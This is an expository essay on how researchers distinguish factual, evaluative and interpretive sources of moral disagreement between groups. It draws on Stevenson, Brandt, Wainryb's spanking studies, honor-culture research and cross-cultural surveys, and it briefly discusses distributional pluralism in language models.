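# Separating Factual, Evaluative and Interpretive Sources of Moral Disagreement Between Groups

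## What are the three sources of moral disagreement between groups?

Two groups, such as countries, religions, political parties or generations, disagree morally when their members tend to give different answers to a moral question. Researchers can easily collect the answers, but finding out why they differ is harder because people may believe different things about the world, care about different things, or understand the question differently.

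Most people in Group A might answer "wrong" to the survey question "Is it wrong for a teacher to cane a disruptive pupil?", while most people in Group B answer "not wrong". Each person's answer is a *verdict*. A group's *response distribution* is the share of the group that gives each possible answer, and the *gap* between two groups on a question is the difference between their response distributions.

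Suppose both groups want pupils to learn and to come to no lasting harm. Most people in Group B believe that a caned pupil behaves better afterwards and soon forgets the pain. Most people in Group A believe that caned pupils grow sullen or violent and learn less. The groups share the same values but judge caning differently because they disagree about what it does to children. Their disagreement then has a *factual source*, a difference in what people believe about the world, such as the effects of an act. The source counts as factual even if both groups are mistaken. Similarly, two sisters might disagree about whether it is wrong to give a feverish child aspirin because only one of them has heard of the rare illness that aspirin can cause in children.

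The same gap could open between groups that agree about every effect of caning, including that it hurts, humiliates and quietens the class. People in Group B may still put order in the classroom above a child's freedom from deliberate pain, while people in Group A do the reverse. Both groups can care about both values and differ only in the *priority weight* of each, which is how much a value counts when it conflicts with another. Or the groups may hold different values. Perhaps many people in Group B think that pupils owe their teachers deference simply because they are teachers, and hardly anyone in Group A does. In either case the gap has an *evaluative source*, a difference in which values people hold or in how much weight they give each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes an example from Stevenson in which a mother does not want her son to play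 football because it is dangerous, and the son agrees about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

The groups may also have answered different questions. A gap has an *interpretive source* when it comes from differences in what people take the question, its words or its answer scale to mean. A *reading* is the particular act and question that a respondent has in mind when answering. Someone in Group B whose former head teacher gave a single light stroke across the palm, under written rules, will probably picture that, while someone in Group A may picture a furious teacher and a child with welts. If they compared the two scenes, they might well agree about both. People may also interpret "wrong" differently, with one person taking it to mean "against the rules" and another "cruel". They may use the answer scale differently too, if some keep "very wrong" for murder and others use it freely.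 Friends who argue about whether it is wrong to drink and drive sometimes discover that one of them meant a glass of wine with dinner and the other meant driving drunk.

Several sources can act at once. Group B may believe that caning works, care more about order and picture a lighter stroke. The sources can also offset each other. If people in Group A believed more firmly than people in Group B that caning works, but minded the pain far more, the difference in beliefs would reduce the disagreement caused by the difference in values.

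When two people disagree about caning, each can explain why. A gap between groups is a difference in the share of members who hold each view, so no one person can explain it. Most of Group A may object to caning, while a minority sees nothing wrong with it and sides with most of Group B. Within Group A's majority, one parent may object because she thinks caning is useless, while her neighbour thinks it is degrading even when it works. Finding the source of the gap therefore means looking at how beliefs, values and interpretations are spread through both groups, and the answer may well be a mixture. Knowing which group a person belongs to reveals little about that person's reasons. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of research on how AI models represent human disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make this point about country and demographic labels, which identify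 a population without explaining why any one member holds a belief.

### Stevenson and the mid-century search for evidence

Many later philosophers take their account of moral disagreement from Stevenson's *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), which separated "disagreement in belief" from "disagreement in interest". People disagree in belief when one believes something the other disbelieves. They disagree in interest when one favours a thing, the other disfavours it, and neither is content to leave the other's interest as it is. In Stevenson's example, two people are planning an evening, and one wants to go to the cinema while the other wants to go to the symphony. They give each other factual reasons, such as that Garbo is on at the cinema or that Toscanini is conducting the orchestra. If the news about Garbo wins over the person who wanted the symphony, then their disagreement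 in interest came from a difference in what they knew, and information was enough to end it. Information may also fail to end a disagreement. Stevenson imagined a sympathetic person and a cold one arguing about a public dole, who might still disagree after discovering every consequence of paying it.

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson's term was "disagreement in attitude", where an attitude is any disposition to be for or against something. An essay he republished in *Facts and Values* (1963) applies the distinction between attitude and belief to a wage dispute. The union wants higher pay and the company does not, so they disagree in attitude. They may also disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company earns. Stevenson gave attitude the main role for two reasons. A true report about wages fifty years earlier is irrelevant to the dispute because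 it would change neither side's attitude. And the argument ends once the company comes to favor higher pay, even if the two sides never agree about the cost of living.

Groups can disagree in attitude without an evaluative source. Groups A and B have opposed attitudes to caning even in the case where they share every value and differ only about what caning does. An evaluative source corresponds to the opposition in attitude that would remain if both sides came to share all their beliefs. According to Stevenson, people usually do not know at the start of an argument how much would remain.

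Stevenson's definitions need some adjusting before they fit a survey. He required that the parties want to change each other's minds, but respondents in two distant countries may not want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Stevenson deals with this by distinguishing the activity of having a disagreement from the state of being in one. A gap between response distributions involves only the state. Stevenson's definition of disagreement in interest also assumes that both parties are for or against the same thing. The interpretive source covers cases where that assumption fails.

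Stevenson conjectured in 1944 that different temperaments, social needs and group pressures would lead distant peoples to opposed attitudes more directly than to opposed factual beliefs, and that this explained why their moral views diverge. He offered no data, and group pressure seems just as able to spread beliefs. For example, a community that approves of caning boys will presumably also pass on stories of boys whose behavior improved after it.

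Anthropologists and philosophers were meanwhile trying to find out whether cultures differ in their values or only in their beliefs. Early in the century the sociologist William Graham Sumner, and after him the anthropologist Ruth Benedict, had supposed that values vary almost without limit. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who had done fieldwork among the Hopi, later reviewed the evidence. In *Ethical Relativism*, Brandt (1967) called a disagreement "fundamental" if it would remain even when people agreed completely about the properties of what they were judging. Suppose one group approves of children killing their parents at a certain stage of feebleness, and another group condemns it. If the first group thinks the killing is necessary for the parents' welfare in the afterlife, both groups may accept that children should do whatever their parents' long-run welfare requires. Their disagreement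 would then be about the afterlife, and so not fundamental.

Brandt thought it difficult to prove that any disagreement is fundamental, because one would have to show that both groups ascribe the same properties to the act. Theft, for example, may not be the same act in two societies with different systems of property. The psychologist Karl Duncker had raised a similar doubt in the 1930s. An investigator can word the question abstractly enough to exclude such differences, but then the informant may not understand it. It is also unclear what would show that a Navajo informant condemns an act. The Navajo language may have no exact equivalent of "morally wrong", and it is hard to say what the absence of guilt would prove.

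By the 1960s, according to Brandt, most social scientists believed in some fundamental diversity of values alongside a good deal of uniformity, such as a universal disapproval of homicide and cruelty. The evidence for the diversity was weaker than this agreement might suggest, because it consisted mostly of observers' reports of what people in a society praised, condemned or prohibited. These reports usually included very little about how those people conceived of the act, which an observer would need to know to rule out a factual or interpretive source.

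### Who needs to tell the sources apart

Philosophers need to separate these sources because of an old argument about whether morality is objective. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Their opponents reply that if people could discover such truths, informed people ought to agree more than they do. The strength of this reply depends on where the disagreement comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), realists attribute many disputes to different beliefs about non-moral facts, as when people disagree over the death penalty because they expect different effects from it. They attribute others to interpretation. People in one society may accept polygamy while people in another reject it, but these judgements do not conflict if each is tacitly about the speaker's own society. A realist would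 be troubled by a disagreement that persisted under the best conditions for inquiry that humans could hope for. Disagreements over values might not persist under those conditions, since self-interest or a lack of reflection may have shaped the values.

Smyth (2021) observes that virtually every prominent moral realist who discusses moral disagreement attributes many cases to differing views of non-moral reality. He argues that this will almost always fail to explain away the diversity that ought to worry realists. John Mackie, who denied that there are moral facts, thought that differences between moral codes mostly reflect ways of life. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. Philosophical argument alone can't settle this dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how much disagreement would survive ideal conditions is essentially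 an empirical question. Most empirical studies of moral diversity, however, were designed for other purposes.

*Deep Conceptual Moral Disagreements* (Sutrop, 2020) argues that people cannot respond adequately to a disagreement until they know which type it is. Evidence about the effects of caning is worth gathering if Groups A and B disagree about those effects, but it will do little if they disagree about what teachers are owed. The paper divides the sources of disagreement differently, into incommensurable fundamental values, different conceptions of the good life, different motivating reasons and different concepts of morality. Most of these look like subdivisions of the evaluative source. The last is closer to the interpretive source, since people with different concepts of morality may mean different things by "wrong".

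Survey researchers face this problem whenever they compare countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Disagreement* calls the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, a "rich source of knowledge" about moral beliefs in more than a hundred countries and how they change. Researchers can safely infer a difference in values from a gap between two countries' answers only if people in both countries hold similar factual beliefs about the act and interpret the question in a similar way.

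AI developers are the newest interested party. Companies commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected in *Position* that this fits a model to an average preference and treats the variation between people as noise. They described several ways a model could reflect many views instead. It could present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt a given perspective on request, or have what they called *distributional pluralism*, meaning that it is as likely to give any particular response to a prompt as the population it is meant to represent.

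The term has lasted. Wu and Bodhwani, whose review covers work up to 14 October 2026, still use it, and write the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

Here *x* is a question, *y* an answer and *g* a group. The left side is the probability that the model gives answer *y* when it represents *g*, and the right side is the share of people in *g* who give that answer. In their invented example, 50% of a city's residents want many more car-free streets, 30% want more with exemptions and 20% want no change. A distributionally pluralistic model would give the three answers in those proportions. In the caning case, it would answer "not wrong" when representing Group B as often as people in Group B do.

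Such a model would be useful for simulating a population or testing a questionnaire before paying for fieldwork. But Sorensen and colleagues also point out that the model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that somebody has to choose the population. A model can also match a population overall while being badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% and 20% of people choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures is wrong about both groups but still matches the combined figure of 50%.

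The formula compares shares of answers and has no term for what the people in *g* believe, what they value or how they interpreted the question, so it cannot identify the source of a disagreement. One way to build such a model is to train it on a population's survey answers, but Sorensen and colleagues thought it unclear how well this would generalize to questions the population had not been asked.

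## When do groups reach different verdicts because they believe different facts?

People who share a moral principle can reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about what an act does. Suppose, for example, that everyone in two groups accepts that the state may execute a murderer only if the execution saves more lives than it takes. Most people in the first group believe that each execution deters three murders that the threat of prison would not have deterred, while most people in the second believe that it deters none. Most of the first group will therefore conclude that the principle allows the death penalty, and most of the second that it forbids it.

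Richard Boyd and other moral realists rely on cases like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why. Disagreements in science generally come from missing evidence, bias or poor reasoning, and they tend to go away as people overcome those obstacles. If a dispute about the death penalty depends on what effects the penalty has, it looks like another case of missing evidence, so it gives no special reason to doubt that there are moral truths.

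The example shows only that a dispute about the death penalty could be factual. Regardless of how many murders execution deters, many people support it because they think murderers deserve to die, and many oppose it because they think the state should never kill a prisoner.

Even where the number matters, a new estimate changes a group's verdict only if it crosses the threshold set by the group's principle. If the group that approves of executions lowered its estimate from three murders deterred to two, it would still approve, since two is more than one.

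Beliefs about the circumstances of an act can have the same influence as beliefs about its effects. In *The Culture of Morality*, the psychologist Elliot Turiel (2002) cites evidence that children who see hostility in an ambiguous act are more likely to retaliate. He also describes a survey of nearly 200 American physicians, who judged six invented cases in which a patient could afford care only if the doctor misreported the symptoms so that the insurer would pay. When the patient needed bypass surgery to survive, 58% of the physicians thought the doctor should deceive the insurer. This fell to 48% for pain relief and nutrition for a patient with incurable ovarian cancer, 32% for a psychiatric referral for depression, and 3% for cosmetic surgery on the nose.

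The same physicians judged all six cases, so the difference between 58% and 3% cannot come from different groups of respondents holding different values. Doctors at two hospitals could differ almost as much if they agreed about when lying is justified but disagreed about whether a particular patient was dying.

Beliefs about circumstances can also hide a disagreement. In *Moral Development in Culture*, Wainryb (2005) describes research among the Druze of northern Israel, a traditional community in which husbands and fathers hold authority. When a man objected to something his wife or daughter did, both male and female participants judged that she should give way, citing duties and family roles. But women and girls also expected that a man might divorce a wife who refused, throw her out or hurt her, and most of them called the men's demands unfair. Researchers who asked only whether she should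 give way would have found agreement and missed this judgment of unfairness.

### Wainryb's study of spanking

Cecilia Wainryb (1991), in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments*, studied the effect of "informational assumptions", her term for what people take to be true about the world when they make a moral decision. Turiel explains that these assumptions need not come from data. A mother may have picked up her idea of how children learn from a theory of child development, from custom or from watching her own children, but she treats it as a fact when she decides how to discipline them.

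Children, adolescents and young adults each judged two stories in which a father spanks his son, causing the same pain in both. The father is tired and frustrated in one story, and the boy has misbehaved in the other. Everyone condemned the tired father, on the grounds that hurting a child is unfair and wrong. They disagreed about the father whose son had misbehaved. Those who approved believed that children learn from pain and that parents sometimes need to spank. Most of those who disapproved believed that spanking doesn't teach children anything, and some were unsure.

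The story about the tired father was a useful addition because it showed that both sides objected to hurting a child for no good reason. It did not show that they minded the pain equally, because someone who minded it only slightly would still condemn a spanking that served no purpose.

Wainryb then asked the participants to judge the act as if the facts were the opposite of what they believed. Those who thought spanking ineffective were to suppose there was proof that it works, and those who thought it effective were to suppose the reverse. Most said their verdict would change. Turiel reports this result without a percentage, so "most" could mean a narrow majority or nearly everyone. Some participants would have kept their verdict, and their reasons presumably included something other than whether spanking works.

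Turiel explains the result using the psychologist Solomon Asch's distinction between a change in how people judge something and a change in what they are judging. To the person judging him, a father who inflicts pain that will teach his son to behave is doing something different from a father who inflicts the same pain to no effect. The disagreement is still factual rather than interpretive, because the participants all judged the same story and disagreed about what the spanking would achieve.

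The logic of the study gives a test for groups. If a gap is purely factual, it should close once the groups hold the same beliefs. Suppose 80% of Group B and 30% of Group A believe that caning improves behavior. Suppose also that, in both groups, 90% of the people who believe this answer "not wrong", as do 10% of the people who don't. The shares answering "not wrong" are then

$$\text{Group B: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

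$$\text{Group A: } 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

The gap is 40 percentage points. If the share of believers in Group A rose to 80%, its share of "not wrong" answers would rise to 74% and the gap would disappear. But if only 60% of the believers in Group A thought caning acceptable, the groups would still be 24 points apart even with the same beliefs, and those 24 points would have to have an evaluative or interpretive explanation.

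Wainryb grouped people by whether they approved of spanking, not by where they lived. To attribute a gap between two countries to a factual belief, researchers would also have to show that the belief is more common in one country than in the other. Her method also relies on people predicting their own verdicts, which they may do badly. Participants who had just defended spanking because it works might also have felt inconsistent if they kept defending it after an interviewer told them to suppose that it doesn't.

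The method does spare researchers from guessing at people's reasons. Turiel mentions a ballot in Oakland, California, on whether to declare the city a "no-spanking zone". Voters rejected the proposal, and he writes that this was "no doubt" because most of them believed that spanking could be effective and necessary. But a voter who thought spanking useless might also have voted against it because she thought family discipline was none of the city's business. The result doesn't show which of these beliefs led people to vote no.

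Even false beliefs about spanking can influence verdicts. Antonia Kish and Peter Newcombe, psychologists at the University of Queensland, suspect that smacking remains popular partly because so many people believe myths about it. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports their view and cites a 2011 survey in which over 40% of UK parents said they had smacked their children. It also describes growing evidence that corporal punishment harms children and their relationships with their parents. Turiel, relying on a 1996 review, had called the evidence about whether spanking works inconclusive. Psychologists therefore also disagreed about the question that divided Wainryb's participants in 1991.

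If verdicts depend on factual beliefs, new knowledge should change those verdicts even when values stay the same. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites Wainryb's study in support of this. It also describes how young people can become more aware of the structural causes of inequality as they grow older, and so more supportive of redistribution. On this account, they are applying concerns they already had to something they have learned, so younger and older children could disagree because they believe different facts.

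People also seem to distinguish factual from evaluative disagreement when they judge others. In later studies by Wainryb and her colleagues, participants heard about cultures in which parents hit their children. Sometimes they were told that people there thought this was all right if the parents wished to do it, and sometimes that people there believed misbehaving children were possessed by evil spirits that only a beating could drive out. Participants were more accepting of the parents who believed in spirits, even when they themselves thought the belief was false. Turiel reports that children make this allowance from about age five.

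### Abortion and the start of life

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel's research group had a standard method for studying how people think about a rule, which was to ask whether an act would still be wrong if nobody had made a rule against it, or if it happened somewhere else. Children typically answer that hitting another child would still be wrong, but that chewing gum in class would be fine if the school allowed it.

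In *Judging social issues*, Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb (1991) asked adolescents and young adults who disagreed about abortion whether it was wrong, whether it should be illegal, and whether it would still be wrong if it were legal or common. They asked the same questions about rape and about killing an innocent person, and almost everyone answered yes to all of them. The two sides also reasoned about these acts in the same way, which suggests that their disagreement about abortion did not come from one side caring less about human life in general.

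Those who accepted abortion mostly considered it a personal choice that took no life, and thought it acceptable even where the law forbade it. Those who thought it wrong varied more in their views, but most thought it should be legal. Most of those who wanted it to be illegal said it would still be wrong if the law allowed it.

Turiel thinks a central reason people disagree about abortion is that they hold different beliefs about when life starts. Those who think it starts at conception see abortion as taking a life, while those who think it starts later, perhaps at birth, do not. The researchers found a strong correlation between this belief and people's verdicts on abortion. The psychologist Judith Smetana had found the same correlation in 1982 among pregnant women whom doctors or others had referred to family planning agencies. Together, the women's beliefs and verdicts strongly predicted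 whether they ended their pregnancies.

Whole societies may also differ over whether a fetus is a complete human being. According to *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (2021), some accept abortion because they consider the fetus not yet complete, for example because it has not been through a rite of passage. Others consider it a human being with a right to life and see abortion as murder.

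This correlation is weaker evidence for a factual source than the spanking study. It could arise because beliefs about when life begins determine verdicts on abortion. But people's values can also shape what they believe, so those who already opposed abortion may have adopted the belief that supported their view.

When life begins is also probably not a purely factual question. Turiel treats it as an informational one, though he notes that biologists have not agreed on the answer. Two people could agree about when a fetus has a heartbeat, when it can feel pain and when it could survive outside the womb, and still disagree about when there is a life that others must protect. Turiel quotes a judicial opinion in which Justice Harry Blackmun combines factual and moral claims. Blackmun wrote that the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb reflects "biological facts", and called it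 the point before which nobody could reasonably regard the fetus as having rights of its own. Biology can establish when a fetus could survive, but whether it then has rights is a moral question. A rite of passage is even further from anything a biologist could settle. Beliefs about who can be harmed, which also matter in disputes between American liberals and conservatives, can raise the same difficulty. Whether spanking improves children's behavior is easier to treat as factual, because psychologists can at least try to measure it.

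The participants' views about particular abortions were not entirely consistent with their general positions. Many who accepted abortion as a woman's choice thought it wrong to have one to choose a child's sex. Many who opposed abortion because it takes a life would allow it after a rape, although they would not have allowed anyone to kill a child born of rape. Turiel concludes that people on both sides were ambivalent about whether a fetus is a life. Another explanation is that they held additional values. Someone certain that a fetus is a life might still think that a woman who has been raped has no duty to carry it, and someone certain that it is not might still object to choosing boys over girls.

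### Giving people new information

Researchers can give people evidence and see whether their verdicts change, instead of asking them to imagine different facts. Ideally, they would randomly choose who receives the evidence, then measure everyone's beliefs and verdicts separately. The answers from people who received no evidence would show how the others would probably have answered without it.

In a study at Southern Methodist University, 118 students without children received information about research on spanking. According to Medical Xpress (2014), one group worked actively through the information online while the other only read summaries. The text, a few sentences long, linked spanking to aggressive and delinquent behavior, poor relationships between parents and children, and a greater risk of physical abuse. Afterwards, 88 of the students (74.6%) thought less favorably of spanking.

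This is a large effect for a few sentences, but its cause is hard to identify. Both groups received information about the research, so comparing them does not reveal what students would have said without it. A student who has just read that spanking is linked to delinquency can easily guess which answer the researchers expect. The text also gave several reasons to object to spanking, so one student might have stopped believing that it improves behavior, while another who had always doubted that might have been alarmed by the risk of abuse. The 74.6% refers to how favorably students viewed spanking, and doesn't separate those who accepted the evidence from those who only became more cautious about expressing approval.

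Rampy (2015), in *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions*, reports a contrary result. Rampy tested the view that moral judgements come automatically from intuitions, and that people mention facts only afterwards to justify them. In one study, American conservatives and liberals rated how relevant various considerations were to morality while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In the other, participants read about a violation of a minority's rights by the government of the United States, Iran or a fictional country called Kasbara. The judgements of conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly between the versions in either study. Rampy concluded that the results favored intuition.

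These results could also have come about if facts matter a great deal. Changing the name of the country may not change any belief relevant to participants' verdicts. A person who thinks persecution does as much damage in Iran as in the United States has no reason to judge the two governments differently. The relevance ratings are even less informative, because they concern morality in general. Someone could rate suffering as highly relevant in every country and still need to know the facts before deciding whether a particular act was wrong.

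The same problem affects any experiment in which people receive information and keep their verdicts. A man who remembers being caned at school, and thinks he was better for it, may read a summary of the research and decide that the researchers are biased. He still believes that caning works, so he still thinks it acceptable. This is what one would expect if his verdict depended entirely on that belief. Researchers can learn from an unchanged verdict only if they also know whether the belief changed.

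The earlier figures for Group B show how much this matters. Suppose researchers give evidence against caning to half of a sample from the group, chosen by lot. In the half that receives nothing, 80% believe that caning improves behavior and 74% answer "not wrong". Perhaps few people trust the evidence, and the share of believers in the other half is 75%. The share answering "not wrong" should then be

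$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

The verdicts have moved by only four points, although belief influences them very strongly. With 100 people in each half, a four-point difference could easily arise by chance, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that facts make no difference. A better measure is the change in verdicts divided by the change in beliefs. Here that is four points divided by five, or 0.8, so for every ten people who stopped believing in caning, about eight stopped accepting it. This assumes that the evidence affected verdicts only by changing that one belief. A text like the one in the Southern Methodist University study, which also warned about abuse, would probably violate the assumption.

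Suppose instead that the evidence persuaded most of the believers, so that their share fell from 80% to 20%. If verdicts depended on the belief as before, the share answering "not wrong" should fall from 74% to 26%. If it stayed at 74%, the researchers would have good reason to think that people in Group B accepted caning on other grounds, such as the view that a disruptive pupil deserves it.

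## When do groups differ in their values or in how they weigh them?

People in Group A might lack the value that leads people in Group B to accept caning even if it doesn't work, or they might hold it but rank it lower.

Imagine that a grandfather telling guests a story gets a date wrong, and his grandson politely corrects him. In one village, most people say the boy did wrong, because they think the young owe deference to the old even when the old are mistaken. People in a neighboring village don't think age entitles anyone to deference. They would object to cruelty, but the boy wasn't cruel, so they see nothing to criticize. They lack a value that their neighbors hold, and moral foundations theory describes American liberals somewhat similarly.

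People in both villages may still agree that friends should be honest with each other and spare each other pain. Suppose a woman learns, while her friend is recovering from an operation, that the friend's husband is having an affair. In one village most people would tell the friend at once, and in the other most would keep quiet. Both villages hold the two values but weigh them differently.

A researcher can tell whether people lack a value or only rank it lower by removing whatever the value conflicts with. Someone who ranks honesty below kindness will still object to a lie that does nobody any good, while someone who places no value on honesty will not. Most people in Group B would presumably condemn a teacher who caned a pupil for no reason, just as everyone in Wainryb's study condemned the tired father. If so, they value freedom from pain but rank it below order in the classroom, and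 they might change their verdict if the strokes were hard enough, unlike people who did not mind children's pain at all.

### The argument by elimination

Researchers cannot observe values directly, so they usually infer that groups differ in their values by ruling out other sources of disagreement. They assume that any gap between two groups comes from factual beliefs, interpretations of the question, values or some mixture of these. They then try to show that the groups share the relevant beliefs and interpret the question the same way. If they succeed, the gap must come from values.

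The conclusion follows, but the premise about beliefs is hard to establish, because nobody can list every belief that might affect a verdict. Suppose researchers ask Groups A and B whether caning improves behavior, and 60% of each group says yes. Group B still accepts caning far more often, so the researchers conclude that its members care less about pain. But they never asked what would happen to the pupil if he weren't caned. In Group B, 80% of people believe that the school would expel him, which they think would harm him more than the cane. In Group A, only 20% believe this, and the rest expect half an hour's detention. If everyone in both groups simply favors the punishment that harms the pupil least, 80% of Group B and 20% of Group A will accept caning. The 60-point gap comes entirely from different factual beliefs, but researchers who asked only whether caning works couldn't distinguish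 it from a difference in values.

Asking about more beliefs makes the inference safer but not certain. A crude question can also miss a difference in belief. If the question is whether caning works, yes or no, someone who is barely persuaded and someone who is completely sure will both answer yes.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, attributing a disagreement to a difference in belief that doesn't influence anyone's verdict. In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, Smyth gives the example of a man who wants to exterminate cockroaches and says it is because they spread disease. The man is probably just disgusted by them, and would want them dead even if they spread nothing. Smyth supposes for illustration that gut intuition explains 75% of moral beliefs. He concludes that non-moral beliefs would then primarily explain both sides' views in only about 6% of disagreements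 (0.25 × 0.25).

This calculation assumes that how one side reaches its view is unrelated to how the other side does. The two are probably related, since some questions lead people on both sides to think about effects. In Wainryb's study, people who approved of spanking and people who disapproved both appealed to what it teaches children. If the two sides always reached their views in the same way, the figure would be 25% instead of 6%. Either way, researchers need evidence that a belief influences verdicts before they can call the source of the disagreement factual.

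### Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi

Brandt tried to rule out factual explanations of moral disagreement through fieldwork. For *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he interviewed Hopi people in Arizona about what they considered right and wrong. One difference from white Americans concerned animals. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and an informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or that animals are rewarded after death, but he found no sign of either. His informants even seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as a prominent early attempt by a philosopher to gather such evidence.

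The beliefs Brandt ruled out were sensible ones to check, but Hopi adults may also have believed that small children do not understand what they are doing to a bird. If so, we can infer little from their silence about how they would judge a man who did the same thing.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams criticized Brandt's study in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). Like Duncker, she thought an act can have different meanings in different societies, so she doubted that Brandt and the Hopi were judging the same thing. Her objection is serious, but if nobody can ever establish that two cultures are judging the same act, nobody can establish that they agree about it either.

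She also argued that cultures are not unified, clearly definable units. Smyth replies that a skeptic about moral knowledge doesn't need disagreement between cultures, because disagreement between human beings is enough. A survey researcher can reply instead that a response distribution records how many members of a group hold each view, so the group does not have to be unified. Brandt can't give this reply, because his evidence was mainly informants' testimony about what the Hopi in general thought.

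### Honor and violence in the American South

In the 1990s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen compared white non-Hispanic Southerners and Northerners in the United States. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) summarizes their surveys, in which Southerners were more likely to call a man's violent response to an insult "extremely justified" and to disapprove of a man who did not respond with violence.

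Nisbett and Cohen also studied how employers reacted to invented job applicants. One applicant had been convicted of accidentally killing a man in a brawl, after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Another had stolen a car when his family was desperate for money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the man who had killed than to the thief, while Northern employers treated the two alike. Comparing two crimes helps rule out the explanation that Southern employers were kinder to anyone with a conviction, because they would then have been kinder to both men.

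Nisbett and Cohen attributed the difference to a "culture of honor," in which a man must answer insults with force to protect his reputation. Many early settlers in the South came from herding regions, such as parts of Scotland, where thieves were less likely to take cattle from a man known for violent revenge.

The philosophers John Doris and Stephen Stich used this research to argue about the nature of morality. In *As a Matter of Fact* (2012), they complain that too many moral philosophers make claims about psychology or anthropology without much concern for the evidence. With Alexandra Plakias, they argued by elimination that Southerners and Northerners really do disagree about violence. They thought it implausible that either group was irrational, and doubted that being quick to use violence served Southerners' economic interests. The two groups also did not seem to disagree about what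 counts as an insult, or to have relevant religious differences.

Nisbett and Cohen's own history suggests a belief that this list omits, which is that a man who backs down will soon suffer something worse. A herder who let an insult pass could expect someone to steal his cattle. If Southerners today are more likely than Northerners to believe this, part of the gap is factual. Fitzpatrick notes that an honor culture can outlast the conditions that produced it, but so can this belief. The employers may also have been thinking about risk. A man who killed under extreme provocation may never face it at work, whereas a thief could steal from the till. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask employers in both regions how likely they thought each man was to offend again.

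Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, and separately Brian Leiter, doubted that the research showed a disagreement about whether violence is permissible. Southerners might only be more willing to forgive it, or might consider it permissible to a greater degree. This objection is reasonable for the employers, who could sympathize with an applicant while thinking that he should never have fought. It is less convincing for the surveys, where people said how justified the violence was. Even if Southerners are only more willing to forgive men who fight over insults, that could be because they value honor more. Fraser and Hauser shared Doris and his colleagues' general aim, but thought that their own cross-cultural research supported it better.

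Doris and Plakias also reported an unpublished study in which the researchers did measure some beliefs. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. The authorities do not know who the murderer is, but a riot will kill many people unless they punish someone immediately, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say that framing him was not the right thing to do. The Chinese students tended to say that it was, and that the townspeople were responsible for his punishment. The groups did not differ significantly on whether the innocent man would suffer or whether riots would have caused suffering.

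Fitzpatrick takes these answers to mean that both groups value individual liberty and social harmony but weigh them differently. The Chinese students' willingness to blame the townspeople fits this reading, since it suggests that they minded what happened to the innocent man. But students who agree that riots cause suffering may still disagree about whether framing someone would prevent one, how likely the town is to discover the truth, and what it would do then. The story stipulates that the plan will stop the riot, but readers don't always accept such stipulations.

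### Intentions in ten societies

People in many countries judge a deliberate harm more severely than an accident. To test whether people do so everywhere, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten societies for *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*. Eight were small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. The paper's co-authors included Stich and Fitzpatrick, who draw different conclusions from this kind of research.

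Each participant heard four stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or ate a forbidden food. In some versions the person acted on purpose, and in others by accident. The remaining versions did not mention intention, but gave the person a reason to do the act or a reason not to. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment, and what others would think of him, each on a five-point scale. The researchers grouped the versions in which the person acted on purpose or had a reason to act as "high intent" and the rest as "low intent".

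Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a more severe rating by about five. If a low-intent act had a 50% chance of being rated at or above some level of severity, the high-intent version would have about an 83% chance. The multiplier was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the forbidden food.

The societies behind these averages differed widely. Intent had the greatest effect in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa. For theft and poisoning, it had little or no effect among the Hadza, the Himba or the Yasawans. But an effect is easy to miss in a small sample. There were 66 participants on Yasawa and an average of about 28 in each of the other societies, of whom only about 14 would have heard a high-intent version of any particular act.

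A second set of stories gave a man various excuses for hitting someone. People in every society judged him much less harshly if he was defending himself or needed to get past someone to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa also judged him much less harshly if he mistakenly thought he was breaking up a real fight, but Yasawans did not. No society judged him less harshly for sincerely believing, against the view of his community, that hitting a weak person to toughen him up is praiseworthy. So Yasawans took some of a man's reasons into account, even though intent made no overall difference to their ratings in the other stories.

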